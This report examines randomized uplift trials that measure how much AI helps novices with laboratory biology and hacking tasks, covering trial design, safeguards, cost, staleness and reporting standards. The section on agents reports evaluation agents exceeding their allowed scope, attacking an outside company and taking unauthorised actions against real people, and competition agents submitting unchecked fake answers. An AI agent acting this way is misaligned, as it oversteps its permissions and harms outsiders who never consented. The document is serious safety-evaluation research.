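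The public record could also be biased if reviewers withhold the most alarming results. Suppose five trials find an uplift of 5 percentage points and five find 25, for an average of 15. If three of the high results stay secret, the published average is about 11. Registering every trial in advance, as Active Site did, at least lets outsiders see that a result is missing.

### What a harmless substitute can show

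Researchers can draw conclusions about a dangerous virus from a trial with a harmless one only if they assume that the dangerous task is about as hard for a novice, for similar reasons, and that AI helps about as much with it. This is plausible for Active Site's trial because the tasks share techniques, such as the clean handling needed to grow cells for any purpose.

The assumption could still be wrong in either direction. Researchers commonly use the substitute virus in gene therapy, so good instructions for it are probably easier to find than for most dangerous viruses, which would make the substitute easier for both arms. AI might help more with the dangerous task if it could piece together scattered information, or less if it had seen too few examples to give reliable advice. Someone handling a dangerous virus also risks infection, which might slow them down or make them give up.

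A harmless task can also be too easy, as the Los Alamos procedure was. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making such a task harder with a shorter time limit, missing materials or mislabelled samples. These changes add no danger, but they may add difficulties that an attacker wouldn't face. For example, if an AI is good at noticing mislabelled samples, the trial will show a large uplift that means little for an attacker whose samples are labelled correctly.

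Nobody can test the assumption by running the dangerous version of the trial. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggests asking specialists and policymakers beforehand how well the substitute represents the real task, and recording what they think different results would imply. This would keep people from deciding that the substitute was poor only after seeing a result they disliked, though it would not prove that the difficulty carries over.

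The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports predictions about a future repeat of Active Site's trial. The forecasters expected that if the repeat found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high.

The forecasters could have trusted the substitute and still expected a fivefold uplift to only double the total risk. If novices accounted for a quarter of today's risk and the uplift carried over completely, their part would rise fivefold and the total would double (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2). If novices accounted for all of the risk, a doubling would mean that only a quarter of the increase carried over. To tell which view the forecasters held, researchers would have to ask them separately who causes outbreaks and how well the substitute represents the real task.

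### Models with safeguards and without

RAND's participants used models with their safeguards on. Aguirre and colleagues report that half of those with AI met refusals. Of these, 40%, or roughly 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups. Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers. The models may still have refused some requests, because developers also train the models themselves to refuse.

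A trial that leaves the model's safeguards in place tests the product as sold, while a trial without them estimates the upper range of the risk. That estimate is relevant if safeguards might fail, or if a developer plans to publish a model's weights, since users can then run the model without the developer's filters. It is not a strict upper limit, however, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

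Results from trials of safeguarded models cannot be compared directly with results from trials of unfiltered ones. Suppose that 20% of people complete a task without AI, 30% with a safeguarded model and 45% with the same model unfiltered. The measured uplift would be 10 percentage points with the safeguarded model and 25 with the unfiltered one, although the model's abilities are identical. A difference between RAND's and Active Site's results therefore does not show that AI helps more in one field than in the other.

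Safeguards can also change during a trial. A researcher working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, although its name stayed the same. The team could no longer access the earlier version. If participants attend at different times, such a change means the results mix the effects of two versions. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until the trial ends.

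Refusals affect some studies more than others. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite safeguards. This is compatible with RAND's finding, because a participant can meet a refusal and still report little difficulty overall. The studies also covered different subjects, and safeguards may be stricter for one than the other.

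Whether to run a trial with the model's safeguards on should depend on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A developer should test a model without safeguards to decide whether it needs them, and with safeguards to decide whether they are good enough. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, seven examined whether AI could enable worst-case misuse. For that purpose, a trial run only with safeguards on can be falsely reassuring, because the model may be more dangerous if someone defeats them. This is partly why *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state which safeguards were active during testing.

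A trial with three arms could measure both effects at once. With the invented rates above, the safeguards would prevent 15 of the 25 points of uplift. Detecting that difference with 90% power would take about 215 people in each arm, or about 640 in total. The researchers would also need the developer's cooperation to switch off the filters, and would have to supervise the unfiltered arm closely.

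### When participants direct agents

An agent may carry out many commands before its operator looks at any of them, whereas a chatbot user can read each command before running it. If the agent can reach the internet, a mistake can affect people who never agreed to take part. A closed test network protects them only if the agent has no other connection.

Early evidence suggests that many operators would not notice such a mistake in time. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones et al., 2026) describes how some participants used agents in the 2026 picoCTF competition, which drew more than 14,000 people. The logs showed automated scanning and many wrong answers submitted faster than anyone could have typed them. Some agents found made-up flags on outside websites and submitted them without checking.

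Several participants learned what their agents had done only after the organisers disqualified them. They protested that they had not meant to cheat, and some asked the organisers to have the misleading websites taken down. Kearns and colleagues call this part of their evidence preliminary. It shows that a person can start an agent and receive its answer without knowing where the answer came from, but not how common the problem is, because it comes from a subset of participants and from people who chose to get in touch.

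Professional evaluators have also lost track of their agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents how OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked an outside company in July 2026. The same month, agents that AISI was testing took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, and a person outside the institute stopped the most serious attempt.

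AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. In some runs, a faulty task description made the task appear impossible within the intended limits, but agents also exceeded those limits in runs where the instructions were sound. The activity began on 25 July. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test, and AISI's general security monitoring caught the activity on 28 July.

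In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the summer's incidents had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. AISI is now introducing live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope, tighter limits on what agents can reach online, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

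Trials with human participants need at least these precautions, because a novice is a weaker safeguard than a professional evaluator. The follow-up by Sperisen and colleagues needed little human oversight, but experienced researchers were running the agent. Researchers should also state in the consent form who is responsible if an agent harms an outsider. They chose the agent and gave it network access, so it would be unfair to hold a beginner responsible for a danger the beginner could not have recognised.

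Safety precautions can change the measured uplift. Agents often download tools from the internet, so testing them on a closed network could understate how much they would help a real attacker. Researchers can reduce this problem by providing local copies of common tools, though they then decide which tools the agent may use.

With live monitoring, researchers also have to decide how to count participants whose agents the monitors stop. Suppose that 75 people direct agents, 30 succeed, and the monitors stop 6 others, a rate close to that in AISI's test. The success rate is 40% if the stopped participants count as failures and 48% if they count as successes. Excluding them gives 43%, but removes people because of something that happened after random assignment. The researchers should choose a rule before the trial begins and also report the result under the alternatives.

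## Why few trials have been run and how quickly they date

By early December 2026, five published studies had compared people who used the AI under test in a hands-on hacking or laboratory task with people who worked without it.

| Study | Date | Field | People | AI | Months from last session to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 study | Published 2024 | Hacking | 62 | Chatbot | Unclear |
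| Los Alamos pilot | Published 2025 | Biology | 10 | Chatbot | Unclear |
| Anthropic's laboratory pilot | 2025 | Biology | 8 | Chatbot | Unclear |
| Hong and colleagues | June to August 2025 | Biology | 153 | Chatbot | About 6 |
| Aguirre and colleagues | September 2025 to January 2026 | Hacking | 157 | Chatbot | About 4 |

The five studies had 390 participants in total, about four-fifths of them in the two largest trials. Anthropic's pilot is the least certain to belong among the five because the public account of it is so brief, but its finding about uplift implies some comparison. No new trial in either field appears to have come out since RAND's in May 2026.

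Several larger or newer studies do not qualify as hands-on uplift trials. The 527 red teams in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, made up of non-experts playing attackers, wrote plans rather than doing hands-on work. METR's November pilot used an ordinary programming task. The 41 competitors Tang and colleagues studied all had an AI assistant, so there was no group without AI for comparison. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared levels of AI autonomy in capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions rather than people with and without AI.

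The hardest study to decide whether to include was Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest between teams with agents and teams without. The table omits it because nobody recorded how much of the work people did in the teams with agents. Including it would bring the total to six studies, and it would be the only one with agents.

More trials exist than have been published. AISI has mentioned laboratory studies with novices but has not published their success rates, and the AI company Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed the people running 16 uplift studies. Nine of the studies were public, four were under review, and the researchers did not expect to publish the other three. Six of the 16 concerned biology, but others covered subjects such as medicine and software engineering, so the figures don't show how many hands-on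 trials of dangerous tasks remain unpublished. Company trials are probably undercounted, because only one interviewee worked for an AI company.

### Staff, money and laboratory space

Luca Righetti, who helped run Active Site's trial, writes in his post for METR that the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of capable staff, above all people who can run operations. He ranks this above cost. Four people gave the trial their full attention for more than a year, designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethics approval, recruiting participants and running the sessions.

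Running the trial took a lot of operational work, which a good statistician may have no talent for. For eight weeks, the team had to supply materials, keep half of the participants from using AI, and collect samples without letting the scorers know who had used AI.

Righetti's ranking is one person's judgement after one trial, and his post also advertised jobs at Active Site. But Paskov and colleagues found other signs that the field is small. They approached 53 researchers, and in the later rounds interviewees often suggested people already on the list. A shortage of staff is also hard to separate from a shortage of money, because better pay would attract experienced trial managers from medicine.

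The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti compares this with two leading biology benchmarks, which he says cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. This comparison understates the relative cost of trials, because evaluators can run a benchmark on every new model for little extra. If a $0.4 million benchmark is useful for ten models, it costs $40,000 per model. A $1.9 million trial of three models costs about $630,000 per model. A better argument for paying for trials is that no benchmark measures what people can do in a laboratory. Righetti also suggests that several AI companies could share the cost.

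Laboratory space limits biology trials, and money alone doesn't quickly solve this. Active Site's 153 participants worked four hours every weekday, so even with two shifts a day, a trial of that size needs about 77 places in a laboratory with suitable containment. A laboratory with 20 places would have to take them in four groups over 32 weeks, and the AI models would change between the first group and the last.

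Hacking trials need only computers, but they can still take months. Each participant in RAND's trial had eight hours, yet data collection took about five months. Recruitment and scheduling probably account for much of that time.

Ethics approval adds to the preparation, though Righetti doesn't say by how much. Approval should be easier for a repeat of a trial that the review board already knows than for a new design. Trials with experts would be slower still, partly because experts are scarce and expensive. Righetti adds that success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, and that research on more dangerous subjects needs closer oversight. He wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now.

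Some of the preparation could become faster. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested having AI agents try out a study before people do. An agent could find an unintended shortcut in a hacking task within hours, at little cost. It would be less useful for finding out whether beginners understand the instructions.

### A trial every six months

According to Righetti, AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Four leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Righetti therefore does not expect a trial before every release. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first, each testing several models. Developers would still run benchmarks on each new model, and the trials would show how well benchmark scores reflect what people can do with the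 models.

This schedule is safe only if developers can correct a bad release. If a trial finds that a model needs stronger safeguards, the company can add them if the model is available only through its own service, but it cannot take back weights it has published. Righetti accepts that his proposal also fails if too much harm could occur between two trials, or if the gap between them is too long.

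Publication delays would weaken the scheme. Active Site's trial was published about eight months after its first session. If a trial of the latest models began every six months and took as long to publish, the newest public result would concern models chosen 8 to 14 months earlier. Starting a trial every three months would reduce the range to 8 to 11 months. Keeping the six-month schedule but publishing four months after the first session would make it 4 to 10 months.

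Publishing faster would thus do more to keep results current than running twice as many trials, and it would probably cost less. Researchers could also give developers and governments preliminary results before the paper is ready. Running two trials a year would still require two teams working in rotation if each trial took a team a year to prepare and run.

Righetti also mentions a "continuous" trial, in which researchers keep recruiting people and observe them as new models appear. This would remove the gaps, but each model would get few participants. If researchers recruited 20 people a month and assigned half to the newest model, and a new model appeared every two months, each model would have 20 users. Such a trial could detect only very large effects for a single model, though it might show a trend across several.

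### What goes out of date

The model is the first part of a trial to become outdated. RAND's AI agents had already solved the challenges from its human trial when that trial's results came out on 28 May 2026. By then, an attacker who could get something better would have had little interest in the chatbots used in the trial.

People's skill with AI also changes, even if the model doesn't. One of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. A trial that measures what people can do with a model this month may therefore understate what they will do with it next year, which developers need to know when they release a model that will stay in use. Another interviewee complained that studies often fail to separate present from future ability.

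The control arm's results stay useful longer, because novices don't get better at pipetting from one year to the next. Righetti considers Active Site's measurement of what novices can do without AI one of the trial's main contributions, since experts had disagreed widely about it. But this baseline will also age as search engines include more AI and participants arrive with more experience using it. Updating the comparison group with each new study can hide a gradual rise in danger, which an interviewee of Paskov and colleagues called a "boiling frog" problem.

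### Giving the old tasks to new models

The most direct way to update a trial is to run its tasks again, as RAND did with agents after its human trial. An autonomous rerun is fast and cheap, but it is evidence about people only if the original kind of participant could get the same performance from the agent. Novices might be unable to install the agent, or it might refuse their requests. The method also assumes that the models did not see the tasks or their solutions in training, which is less likely the more fully the researchers published them. An agent also cannot rerun a bench task without a person or a robot to do the physical work.

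Rerunning the tasks with new participants avoids the first assumption but costs nearly as much as a new trial. Someone Paskov and colleagues interviewed said it was hard to answer reviewers who ask why a study did not include some other model. Researchers can add a model to a benchmark in an afternoon, but to add one to a trial they would have to recruit another group of participants.

Researchers could halve recruitment by giving all the new participants AI and comparing them with the old control arm. This assumes that people today would do no better without AI than the earlier group did. If the old control arm succeeded 20% of the time but today's novices would succeed 28% of the time with the same resources as that arm, the assumption is wrong. A new AI arm that succeeds 40% of the time would then show a gain of 20 percentage points when the true gain is 12. A new control arm of 25 people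 would not reliably reveal the 8-point shift in the success rate without AI.

Researchers could also give some of the new participants the model from the old trial, as in METR's comparison of older and newer models. If those participants did about as well as the original AI arm, the change in people and conditions probably had little effect, and any further gain with the new model could be credited to that model. This requires the developer to keep the old version available. Paskov and colleagues recommend clear version labels and secure access to fixed versions, which would help with both the original study and later comparisons.

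### Putting recorded questions to new models

Trials with chatbots produce thousands of recorded questions. Researchers can put these questions to a newer model and check whether its answers are better, without recruiting new participants. This method works for laboratory tasks. In the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis of Active Site's transcripts, Rodriguez and colleagues used newer models as a comparison to judge which of the 2025 mistakes had disappeared.

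Replaying a recorded conversation with a new model assumes that the participant would have asked it the same questions. This is reasonable for the opening question, but each later question depends on the answer before it. If the old model recommended the wrong DNA and the participant then asked how to handle it, a new model may correct the error or just answer the question about handling. Either way, the rest of the recorded conversation would not have happened with the new model. Researchers could replay only the opening questions. They could also have another AI play the participant once the answers diverge, but they would then have to show that the simulated novice is as confused as a real one.

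The method also assumes that better answers lead to more success. If a new model raised the share of correct answers from 40% to 90%, and people followed correct advice 70% of the time, the share who received and followed correct advice would rise from 28% to 63%. That is a gain of 35 points rather than 50, and the gain in completed tasks would probably be smaller still because some of those people would fail at the lab work.

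Rodriguez and colleagues focused their analysis of DNA assembly failures on the step of choosing the DNA pieces, partly because they expected models to be able to give correct advice on it and could easily check the outcome in notebooks. That was a sensible place to start, but models may improve faster on a step with a clear right answer than on advice about why a culture looks unhealthy, so progress on that step shouldn't be taken as progress on the whole task.

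### Estimating uplift from benchmark scores

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the link between benchmark scores and real attacks, then update the estimate whenever a new AI model is tested. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such risk models, each for a different type of cyberattack. They estimated yearly damage from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. To estimate the chance of success, they divided an attack into steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

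In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $50,000 of damage per success, for a total of $1 million a year. If AI raises the number of attackers to 120, the attempts to 15 each and the success rate to 3%, the total rises to $2.7 million. A hands-on trial measures only the change in the success rate, which here is a factor of 1.5.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without AI from case studies, threat reports and expert review. For one type of attack, nine cybersecurity experts then judged how the factors would change if AI reached given scores on two benchmarks of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. The experts discussed their disagreements and estimated again. To get more estimates, the researchers also had language models act as experts, and one human expert checked the models' answers for implausible values.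 A simulation then drew repeatedly from the ranges of estimates to produce a range for the total damage.

In seven of the nine cases, the modeled damage was greater with the AI of the time than without it. In the models, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

The approach assumes that experts know how a benchmark score translates into help for an attacker, and that this relationship holds for later models. Both assumptions are weak. Hardly anyone has measured the relationship, and specialists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in Active Site's trial, so their judgement about it deserves caution. An agent may also help a novice far more than an older chatbot with the same score, because the novice no longer has to carry out the model's advice. And once models solve every task in a benchmark, the score can't distinguish a model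 that barely manages them from one that could do much harder work.

Errors in the four factors also multiply, so if each is too high by half, the estimated damage is about five times too high. Murray and colleagues found that their experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success, and that they disagreed more when the benchmark task was harder. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable models, which developers most need to know about. The simulated experts gave less uncertain estimates than the human ones, especially at high capability levels, but that isn't evidence that their estimates were accurate.

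Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions at this stage. They see more value in publishing numbers that show precisely where experts disagree. A trial could then settle some of these disagreements, at least those about the chance of success.

Regular trials would let researchers test all these methods. Before each trial, separate teams could register predictions of its outcome, one using replayed questions, one autonomous runs and one benchmark scores. After several trials, researchers would know which method came closest and could rely on it more between trials. They can't make this comparison yet because only two trials so far have had more than 100 people, and those were in different fields.

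### What a trial report should disclose

An old result is easier to reuse if its report states exactly what happened. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist for reports on AI evaluations, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under this checklist, a report should give the exact model version, how evaluators got the model to perform, the range of uncertainty, and the results that would confirm or rule out a dangerous capability. If the evaluation compares the model with people, the report should also describe who they were and how the researchers recruited them and encouraged them to perform well.

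Under the checklist, developers should predict how performance will change in the near future and state how long they had to interpret the results before release, both of which bear on how quickly results date. They should also report notable disagreements about what the results mean. The checklist was written for chemical and biological benchmarks, though an appendix offers preliminary advice on uplift studies. It covers the quality of reporting, so a badly designed trial could meet it in full.

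*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines specifically for trials with people and offers a template for the main claim. A claim in this form, with invented numbers, might read: among adults who had never attempted an intrusion, assignment to a named chatbot raised the completion rate for one attack chain by 12 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 22), compared with internet access alone, in eight-hour sessions held in spring 2026. The researchers should add that wider conclusions need more evidence. Because the claim specifies the chatbot, task and date, a reader in 2028 could see what had gone out of date.

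The guidelines describe four levels of openness. At the first, researchers disclose whether they took steps such as registering their plan and sharing their data. At the second, they make the materials available. At the third, someone independent confirms that the materials are complete and that the code produces the reported results. At the fourth, other researchers repeat the analysis, try different reasonable methods on the same data, or run the study again with new participants. In the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis, an example of the fourth level, classifying the same participants differently changed the explanation for many of the failures.

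These standards could worsen the shortage of trials if funders required all of them at once. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that some teams will find them demanding, but rejects partial adoption because strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. It also notes that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. Naming the model version or publishing the dates adds almost nothing to a trial's budget, while recruiting enough people to compare subgroups may double it. Small pilots should at least make the inexpensive disclosures, and their conclusions should be modest.

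Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models may provide, and that researchers agree on standard uplift tests for hacking, with common tools for collecting the data. Without such tests, developers' figures would not be comparable.

### Combining small trials

If one trial of 150 people is too hard to organise, five teams could each run one with 30 and combine the results. The teams would need to set the same task, define success the same way, give the control arm the same resources and recruit similar participants. They would also need to use the same model version, or test enough versions to estimate the differences between them. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues propose shared libraries of tasks, so that teams don't each have to design and pilot their own.

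Splitting a trial between several sites would lose little precision if the effect differed only modestly between them. If about half of the participants succeed, a trial at one site with 75 people in each arm has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for the difference between arms. If the same number of people are split equally between five sites, and the true effect varies between sites with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin for the average effect rises to about 18 points.

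Analysts must compare the arms within each trial before combining results across trials. Suppose one team uses an easy task and gives AI to 30 of its 40 participants, while another uses a hard task and gives AI to 10 of 40. With or without AI, everyone has an 80% chance of succeeding at the easy task and a 20% chance at the hard one. If analysts simply pool the participants, 65% of AI users and 35% of the others succeed, and AI appears to raise the success rate by 30 percentage points.

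Combining the published studies would be of little use. The hacking studies differed from one another in their tasks and the outcomes they measured, as did the laboratory studies. Even if the three laboratory studies had matched, the 153 people in the trial by Hong and colleagues would make up almost 90% of the combined sample.
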